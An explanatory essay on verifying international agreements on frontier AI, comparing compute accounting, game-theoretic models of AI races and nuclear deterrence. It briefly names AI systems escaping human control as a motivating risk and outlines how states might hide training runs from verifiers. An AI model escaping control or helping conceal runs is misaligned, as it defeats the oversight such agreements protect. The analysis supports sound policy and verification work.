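# Why international coordination on advanced AI is hard: verification of foreign AI programmes compared with nuclear arms control and pandemic cooperation

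## What an agreement on advanced AI would have to verify

In international coordination on advanced AI, states try to agree on which AI systems they and their companies may build and how they may use them. The systems concerned are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rival states have limited dangerous technologies before, including nuclear arms, and they usually wanted a way to check that the other side complied. Checking is unusually difficult with AI because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what the computers inside are calculating.

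### How companies build and run a model

A frontier model is a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, a developer feeds it text, code and images and has it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers to make the next batch slightly better. This long computation is called a training run. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference.

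Both jobs need AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Operators install thousands of them in data centres, buildings with heavy power lines, cooling plant and fast cabling that lets the chips work as one machine. Computing work, or compute, is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment.

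Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Ten thousand such chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand would need 29. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. On the same assumptions, all of those chips together would finish the run in about four hours. Because the run would use only about one two-thousandth of the stock's annual capacity, anyone looking for it would need fairly exact accounts.

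The chips can also switch between jobs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between rival AI powers, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. All three run on the same hardware, so a data centre that answers customers' questions this month could train a new model next month. A count of a state's chips therefore gives an upper bound on what it could have trained, but finding out what it did train is a separate and harder task.

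### Who holds the chips

The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big cloud companies among them also host models by other developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A verifier may therefore need records from both the model's developer and the owner of the chips.

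Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese firms also buy foreign chips where they can and rent time in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in rented overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Renting complicates any agreement because a company from one party can carry out a training run in a state that has not signed.

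The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count only three producers of the fast memory these chips need (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) and one maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits (ASML in the Netherlands). Because there are so few suppliers, a verifier could learn a good deal from their sales records about how many chips exist and where they went, provided that the suppliers' governments cooperate.

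### Why a state might want limits on its rivals and on itself

The case for limits starts from harms that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of verification, names two: models that make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and highly capable systems that escape human control. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds the fear that a rival state which controls a superintelligence might gain a decisive and permanent military advantage. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the American and Chinese leaders' meeting in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

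Restraint by one state alone solves little. Baker and colleagues point out that if only one country makes sure its systems cannot help terrorists, it still faces the same hazard from other countries' systems, and it has weakened its own industry. It may also lose its lead. In Gan's model, with illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind catches a leader that has stopped after 12 months. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists turned the US Congress away from strict safety rules by arguing that such rules would hand the American advantage to China, and that Beijing backed away from its own stricter proposals amid talk that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

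Some states might do without an agreement, at least for a while. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that the United States could perhaps keep control of frontier AI by itself if it strongly restricted chip exports and protected model weights very well against theft. Domestic law would then be enough. This option depends on the American lead and offers China nothing.

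People compare AI with nuclear weapons because some researchers consider its risks as serious as those of nuclear war, and because the United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit their arsenals during the Cold War while each hid a great deal from the other. They compare it with pandemics because an accident or oversight in one country can harm all the others, so every state has a stake in the others' precautions and in early warning.

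### Monitoring, verification and the compute threshold

Monitoring means gathering evidence about what another party is doing, and verification means using that evidence to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. For example, monitoring might produce a satellite photograph of a large new building with cooling towers. Concluding from the photograph that a state has an undeclared data centre that breaks the agreement is verification, and two honest analysts may disagree about that conclusion. Verification cannot provide certainty, but Scher and Thiergart write that its mechanisms give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

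Baker and colleagues distinguish verification from enforcement, which is what happens after a violation is found. Nuclear practice also separates the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's nuclear inspectorate, judges whether states comply and refers apparent breaches to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Verification also does not show whether the rule itself is good. A verifier might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model was trained with less than the permitted compute, but the model might still be dangerous.

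Most proposals apply their rules only to training runs or chip clusters above a compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten define this threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can state it as a total (FLOP), which applies to a training run however long it takes, or as a processing speed (FLOP per second), which applies to a cluster whatever its owner does with it.

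Baker and colleagues favour counting compute over tracking a frontier model's other inputs, because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little physical space that tracking them would be far more intrusive. AI chips have narrower uses than electricity and are bulky in the quantities that matter. The paper deals only with large-scale activity, which it defines as the work that thousands of high-end chips do over several months. This limit keeps inspectors away from universities, small firms and home computers, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a finished frontier model may not need thousands of chips to do harm.

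### The reference case

Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their study as an answer to how the governments of the United States and China would verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement on AI development. This section uses the same two countries as its reference case. Under the hypothetical agreement considered here, each government must declare every training run above a compute threshold that its agencies or companies carry out, whether at home or in rented facilities abroad, and must let the other government monitor the run. This section leaves the threshold unspecified for now. It also leaves open whether the agreement bans some declared runs or makes them conditional on safety tests, because the verifier has to establish much the same facts in either case.

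Gan models one of the more ambitious schemes, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and later halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The reference case requires much less, but even that is well beyond present practice. The two governments now talk about AI but have no verified limit on it of any kind. In November 2026 they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how that understanding will work.

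### What the verifier has to find out

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party that tries to show it is complying, whether or not it is. In the reference case, this is a government that also answers for the companies on its territory. The Verifier is the party that checks, either the other government or an international body. The process begins with confidential declarations of which large clusters the Prover's organisations own and what they have used them for. Declarations of use are far more sensitive because they would cover model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's core secrets. The scheme therefore relies on some technical means of testing this material without the Prover handing it over.

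The Verifier then has to establish that work took place as declared. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a company reports a training run of half that size. The run may have been bigger than reported. The company may also have labelled another large training run as inference for customers, or as something unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation. The Verifier therefore has to check every kind of large job on AI chips, including those that the agreement does not restrict.

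A developer might accurately declare a run that breaks the rules, such as one that lacked a required approval, and hope that nobody notices. The Verifier therefore also has to check that declared runs comply with the rules. If the rule is a simple compute limit, the Verifier only has to compare the declared compute with the limit. The check is much harder if the rule covers what a model can do or what data went into it (prohibited biological sequences, for instance), because the Verifier then has to test the model or search the data.

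Known data centres may also do undeclared work. To detect it, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the Verifier estimates how much computing a site's chips could have done in a period and checks whether the declared jobs account for it. The margin for error is small. A site with 100,000 chips, at the speeds assumed earlier, does about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the declared jobs account for 90 per cent of that, the remaining tenth is enough for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top developers, so an agreement about a few training runs would require the Verifier to learn something about the business of many companies that will never attempt such a run.

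The remaining chips are those whose location the Verifier does not know. They may be in an undeclared building, in an undeclared hall of a declared data centre, or spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together over a network. They expect that, once an agreement bans large runs, violators would prefer this arrangement to a single conspicuous site.

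Little is publicly known about where AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI survey that located the facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, partly because information about China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. A single well-connected cluster of 660,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under five days.

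These figures are weak evidence that secret frontier projects exist. The survey targeted only large sites and relied on public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, without the help that parties to an agreement would owe each other. But the figures do show how much an agreement's initial declarations would have to add to what outsiders can learn on their own.

Some agreements would not need all of this verification. A state can prove that it trained a particular model in a particular way by opening only that run to scrutiny. To prove that it conducted no other large run, as the reference case requires, it must account for all its large-scale compute. Baker and colleagues infer that a regime's chance of catching a violation is about equal to the chance at its weakest check, because a violator can choose which check to face. If three checks would each catch a violator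 nine times in ten and the check for hidden sites three times in ten, a careful violator will build a hidden site. This estimate leaves out violations that are small at each point but large in sum, such as a run that uses some unaccounted hours at a known data centre and some hidden chips elsewhere. To catch these, they suggest a margin, with each check designed to detect violations at perhaps half the threshold that the agreement sets.

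## When rival states agree to limit themselves

A government will accept this much checking only if it expects to gain from the agreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, suggests four conditions under which two rivals can keep to a limit that neither would keep alone. Both must do better under the limit than in open competition. Each must have a reasonable chance of noticing if the other cheats. Whoever notices must be able to respond in a way that leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied. And both must care enough about the future for the threat of that response to influence what they do now.

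### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the race as a single decision. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from managing risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or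 war.

The report doesn't specify these values, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, a slower state has a one-in-four chance of winning, and accelerating lowers a state's payoff by 1. Each cell lists state 1's expected payoff, then state 2's.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
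| State 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If state 2 holds back, state 1 does better by accelerating (7 instead of 6). If state 2 accelerates, state 1 still does better by accelerating (5 instead of 3). State 2 faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 5, although both could have had 6 by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless because each state would rather break its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

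The game changes if acceleration costs each country 3.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| State 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A state now does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and it accelerates only if it expects the rival to accelerate. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is stable once both states expect it, but getting both to expect it is difficult.

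The RAND model changes from one game to the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra chance of winning from accelerating multiplied by the extra value of winning. In the example this is 0.25 × 8, or 2. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks, and that agreement becomes possible if both think the risks outweigh the benefits. Mutual acceleration is stable in either case. Once a rival has accelerated, both countries bear the cost c anyway, so a country that holds back gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, an assumption the report lists among its limitations.

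Other writers think AI is already a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, point out that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. Anyone can run the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and OpenAI chose to exclude Chinese users. In their account, the reward for cooperation is partly commercial gain and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. The argument works well for trade and everyday use but is weaker for military power, because the ability to share a model does not show that governments would prefer joint restraint to being ahead alone.

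Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why a race for it would risk great-power war and loss of control. They think these risks are so great that states that want to survive face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

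The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make that comparison the main variable of their model. They assume, from expert surveys, that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of disaster. If the winner gains everything and the two states are equally capable, their formulas imply that both states race when the harm from a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

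The two states' calculations differ when one has a lead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both move at the same pace, the same formulas give a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leader pauses whatever its rival does and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence indicates concern but does not show how much military advantage any government would give up.

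### A race that may end suddenly

States can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly. A state that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation in every later round, and it will comply if it values those benefits enough. This fails when both sides know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both cheat in it. Restraint in the round before then has no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both cheat from the start.

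AGI creates a related problem because its arrival ends the game, though nobody knows when. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p, and the countries meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Here C is a country's return in each round when both hold back, and F is its return if it accelerates alone. With the numbers in the first table, the term in square brackets equals 1. C must then exceed F by about 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and by 1 if the chance is 50%. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer.

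Even the smaller figure is hard to meet, since a country that accelerates alone would normally expect to earn more from AI, at least for a while. The requirement is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently after any violation. With that threat in place and AGI distant enough, both countries need only earn more by holding back together than by accelerating together. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the threat works only if a country can tell that its rival has stopped cooperating.

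### How good monitoring has to be

Monitoring can deter cheating even if it sometimes fails to detect it. In Gan's model of a pause, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and escapes timely detection, and 1.0 if the other side detects the cheating in time and the race resumes. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection makes cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wants to prevent a breakout, in which a rival gains the forbidden capability before anyone can respond, may therefore insist on much better monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

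Most later work on verification draws on the model in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), in which a monitoring state and an arming state bargain repeatedly over a disputed issue. In each period, the monitoring state either makes an offer or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest in new arms. The monitoring state learns immediately if the investment succeeds, but it may not detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

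Without a deal, the arming state invests because new arms would let it demand better terms, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or pays for a response. The arming state also keeps inspectors out. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that it does this because what inspectors learned could weaken it in a conflict, not to hide the investment, which both sides expect.

A deal would spare both sides the costs of arming and responding. Coe and Vaynman first consider a closed deal, which each side checks with its own intelligence alone. Such a deal is possible if and only if

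δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of a payoff one period from now, compared with the same payoff today | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret investment produces the new arms | 0.1, then 0.2 |
| τ | Chance per period of detecting an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | Total value that the deal adds for the two states, compared with the deal's collapse | 2 |
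| k | Cost of one period of investment | 0.2 |
| W | What the arming state can expect from a conflict once it has the new arms | W − V = 10 |
| V | What it can expect if the other side catches it and the deal ends | W − V = 10 |

The right-hand side is the incentive to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of the investment. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, and the arming state loses it if the investment comes to light. This happens if the investment succeeds (probability λ), or if it has not succeeded but the other side detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)).

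With λ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.75 and the left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least about 0.33. With λ at 0.2, the right-hand side rises to 1.7 and τ must be at least about 0.87. A state that can arm twice as fast therefore needs much closer monitoring. This example holds the other values fixed, but in the full model S and V depend on λ and k, so it shows the direction of the effect and is not an estimate.

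How often the monitoring state checks also matters. If it checks twice as often, each period between checks carries half the cost and about half the chance of success. At λ = 0.2, the chance of detection needed per check then falls from 0.87 to about 0.41.

Coe and Vaynman draw practical conclusions from the inequality. A state already skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a beginner, because its secret effort is more likely to succeed quickly. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less. Technologies with civilian uses are hard to cover with a closed deal, because intelligence agencies struggle to tell a violation from ordinary business. Most of these considerations make an agreement harder with a state that has a large stock of AI chips, because it can switch them to a forbidden training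 run quickly and with little outward sign.

### When inspection gives away too much

If a state's own intelligence is too weak to verify an agreement, the other side can admit inspectors, report its activities or leave equipment in view of satellites. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. It makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal where to aim a missile or which units are short of equipment. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

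Coe and Vaynman prove that two rival states could always reach a deal if inspectors could learn whether a state was complying and nothing else. This holds however great the temptation to cheat, and even if the response to cheating would be slow and ineffective. The result is surprising because the usual explanation for failed arms control is that one side would gain too much by cheating.

Without a deal, the arming state would arm, and the other state would know about it and respond slowly. If monitoring under a deal were perfect, a violation would lead to the same events, so the monitoring state would take no extra risk by signing. The arming state would gain nothing by cheating that it could not have had without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming and responding while the deal lasted. The proof requires frequent checks. In the example above, once λ passes about 0.22, even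 certain detection at the end of each period comes too late to deter an attempt. Coe and Vaynman avoid this by assuming that periods are short, so that the arming state can achieve little in any one.

In practice inspectors also learn other things, so the openness of a deal has to fall between two limits. It must be high enough that the monitoring state would catch cheating often enough to deter it, but not so high that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. The inspected state can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal must divide a limited amount of value so that each side gets at least as much as it would from these alternatives. If deterrence needs a detection chance of 0.87 and anything above 0.7 would expose the inspected state to attack, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments.

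The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must see and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on assembling weapons from it. Fissile material is produced slowly in a few large plants, whereas weapons could be assembled quickly and on a small scale at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit places full of unrelated secrets. A country with a free press and privately owned plants also has less to lose from inspection than one whose army runs the plants and whose government conceals the state of the economy.

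The years between the world wars fit this account. Britain resisted the inspections that general arms limits would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful limits of the period applied only to capital ships, the largest warships, whose construction spies could track without inspections. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq after 1991 and in the superpowers' Cold War negotiations. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore an important obstacle, though this does not prove that it caused every failure to agree.

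Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart, so inspectors would have to look closely. Both the armed forces and the economy also use it widely, so close inspection would expose a great deal. On this view, an AI agreement could fail even if both governments wanted one. A way to verify compliance while revealing little else would remove this obstacle, which is why technical work on verification puts so much effort into protecting secrets.

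### What the model takes for granted

Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is costly and that the states could divide the savings from avoiding it, but real governments may not see any savings. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that today's great powers have shown little interest in nuclear limits because their leaders think they lose little without an agreement. During the Cold War, leaders changed their minds only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Weisiger adds that a government that seems eager to negotiate invites the other side to demand concessions on unrelated disputes. An agreement that would benefit both can therefore stall while each waits for the other to ask for it.

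The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) doubts that the gain would be shared at all. It argues that China is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and so benefits from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. This is a reason to demand strong verification if China would speed up in secret, but the argument is weaker if China would comply, because a verified limit would also hold China in second place. NIPP also objects that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general industrial capability. Limits on compute only partly answer this objection, because counting chips reveals little about what a state can do with them.

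The second assumption is that the injured state can and will respond. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm, but a government that had paused its own AI programme for several years might have lost the staff and running projects it needed to resume quickly. It might also decide not to resume. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country races and 40 per cent if both do, and a country benefits from restarting if it discovers cheating. If the second figure were above about 53 per cent and everything else stayed the same, restarting would do the country more harm than good. The rival could then cheat without fearing a response. So the danger of a race gives both countries a reason to sign an agreement, but it can also make it hard to believe that either would restart to enforce it.

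### Political change as an opening

States do reach arms control agreements despite these obstacles. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Governments sign at some moments and not at others, even when the balance of power and the cost of monitoring have hardly changed. Vaynman attributes this to domestic politics. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes foreign observers less sure that a country will go on behaving as it has.

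This kind of uncertainty leads states to agreement in two ways, depending on what they believed before. States that had trusted each other and relied on informal understandings hedge by writing the terms down, usually with light monitoring such as exchanging reports. States that had expected each other to cheat become willing to risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

To see how the second path works, suppose a deal is worth 2 to a state if its rival is sincere. If the rival means to cheat, the state loses 5 without inspections and 1 with them, because inspectors would give early warning. A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat expects to lose 0.7 even with inspections, so it refuses. At 50 per cent, it expects to gain 0.5 with inspections and lose 1.5 without them. A deal with inspections is now worth trying, although the rival has not become trustworthy and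 the state still expects it, on average, to behave as before.

The United States and China would be on this second path. A change of leadership in either country might open a negotiation even if nobody knew whether the new leader was friendlier, and any resulting agreement would need strong verification from the start. Vaynman claims only that such moments make agreements more likely on average. Vaynman also assumes that states can gain from mutual restraint, so the book's argument does not apply to a government that sees no such gain.

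### A leader that expects to win for good

A government that expects to win permanently is the least likely to see a benefit in an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way by every instrument of power and keep that position indefinitely. A leader confident of reaching it would have little reason to join an agreement, since any share of the benefits would be worth less to it than victory. The threat of later punishment would not restrain it either, because its rivals could no longer punish anyone. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies this reasoning to both sides. If the winner's monopoly is nearly endless and fatal for the loser, each government may launch a system it knows is unsafe because it fears the other's system more.

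The leader could promise not to use its advantage against its rivals, but Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. A penalty large enough to restrain a government today may look trivial once AI has multiplied its power, and the officials who made the promise may have left office or changed their minds. An aggressive government could also behave well until it had the advantage and then break its promise.

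All of this depends on a lasting monopoly, which many analysts doubt. Vaynman and Volpe expect rivals to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and a leader to be unsure how large its lead is or how long it will last. They cite Chinese models that compete with Western ones despite export controls. The American lead in AI compute is evidence against their view. An essay in Lawfare argues from the history of weapons technology that AI capabilities will spread faster than earlier weapons did, so a temporary lead is of little use unless the leader uses it to disable its competitor for good.

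In the winner-takes-all case modelled by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with an 88 per cent chance of victory pauses whenever its rival does, however little it fears a catastrophe, because it will probably win anyway and can do so safely. But the pause is temporary and one of the two states still wins in the end, so the result does not show that a confident leader would accept a permanent limit on frontier AI, which would require it to give up victory itself. A leader might still accept such a limit if it doubted that victory would make it safe. Patell and Guest give one strong reason for doubt. They argue that an AI advantage would be decisive only if it reduced the harm from a rival's retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level that the leader could accept.

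## Mutual assured destruction and whether AI has an equivalent

The United States and the Soviet Union each spent decades looking for a nuclear advantage that would limit the other's retaliation to a bearable level, and neither found one. Strategists call the result mutual assured destruction (MAD), a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Some writers on AI hope that a similar standoff could hold back a race to superintelligence, with much less verification than a formal agreement would need.

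### How a second strike deters a first

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that the action would bring it too much harm or is too unlikely to succeed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say nuclear deterrence rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. The superpowers secured it by spreading their warheads among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, so an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once.

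Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent. It would destroy all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Even if the chance for each submarine were 99 per cent, at least one would survive about one time in ten, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. A first strike could therefore succeed by ordinary military standards and the attacker could still lose many of its own cities.

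Survivable forces deter only an adversary that knows about them, and each superpower had a fair idea of what the other's weapons could do. Each could also expect to recognise an attack and know who had launched it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, puts a clear red line first among the conditions that make MAD work. A large nuclear attack would clearly cross such a line, because nobody would mistake it for routine activity.

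James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in stressing that nuclear weapons let a state devastate its enemy's population without defeating its army first. A country's size therefore matters much less than it used to. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and far fewer warheads, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. War between nuclear powers remains possible. Fearon compares their crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk, and the side that cares more about the issue may outbid the stronger one.

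### A treaty to keep both sides vulnerable

MAD needs no agreement, because each side can protect its own ability to retaliate by making its forces hard to destroy. Arms control was partly a way to stop new weapons from undermining that ability, and missile defence was a particular worry. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads before an attack and 50 afterwards. An enemy shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads would let through 100 if the state launched everything before being attacked, but only 5 if it launched afterwards. The shield is therefore most useful to whoever strikes first, which gives both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis.

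The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower only two missile-defence sites, and the parties later cut this to one. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that American officials supported the limits for conflicting reasons. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to preserve the standoff. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to make US missile defences much better than Soviet ones, but they accepted limits because Congress would not pay for a large system. In August 1969 the Senate had approved the first phase of such a system only because the vice-president broke a tie.

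When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It then proposed thousands of interceptors around American missile silos, while the Soviet Union would keep its single site at Moscow. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger settled on equality because they concluded the Soviets would accept nothing else.

Laird and Packard also won terms that limited what the United States gave up. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any component test would have been a violation, but they accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own tests. The treaty did not restrict research, and it let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001.

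The evidence on Soviet motives is thinner, but Maurer sees reason to believe that Soviet leaders also kept seeking some margin of superiority. There is therefore little evidence that the superpowers accepted parity as a principle. They lived with it because their attempts to escape it failed or cost too much. An AI equivalent would also have to withstand governments' attempts to escape it.

### How a lead in AI differs from a nuclear attack

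Both superpowers knew what a nuclear warhead does to a city, and each knew that the other knew it. Governments have no such common understanding of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of AI's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win.

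Governments may also never face one obvious moment of danger. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, expects capabilities to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Mazarr says Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. But Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of losing the race could lead to an attack whether or not the fear is justified.

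The most important disagreement is over whether a lead in AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. Fearon thinks this unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, put its missile submarines in large inland lakes. A perfect missile shield would be even harder to build, because an enemy could overwhelm it or deliver warheads in other ways. Part of this case relies on work by Edward Geist suggesting that some of the necessary calculations are intractable, which is risky to assume about future AI. The impossibility of a rehearsal is a better argument, because a leader would not know how far to trust even a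 brilliant plan, whatever computing power produced it.

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the opposite view. It accepts that nuclear weapons buy time to build more resilient forces, but argues that a state without comparable AI could not build them fast enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about pace. Fearon expects the leader to be slow as well, because it would have to turn designs into factories, weapons and trained units. If Fearon is right, MAD will survive the arrival of superintelligence, and a state that loses the race will still be very hard to conquer. States would then have less to gain from winning the race, or from attacking a rival to stop it from winning. Rendall and colleagues caution that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

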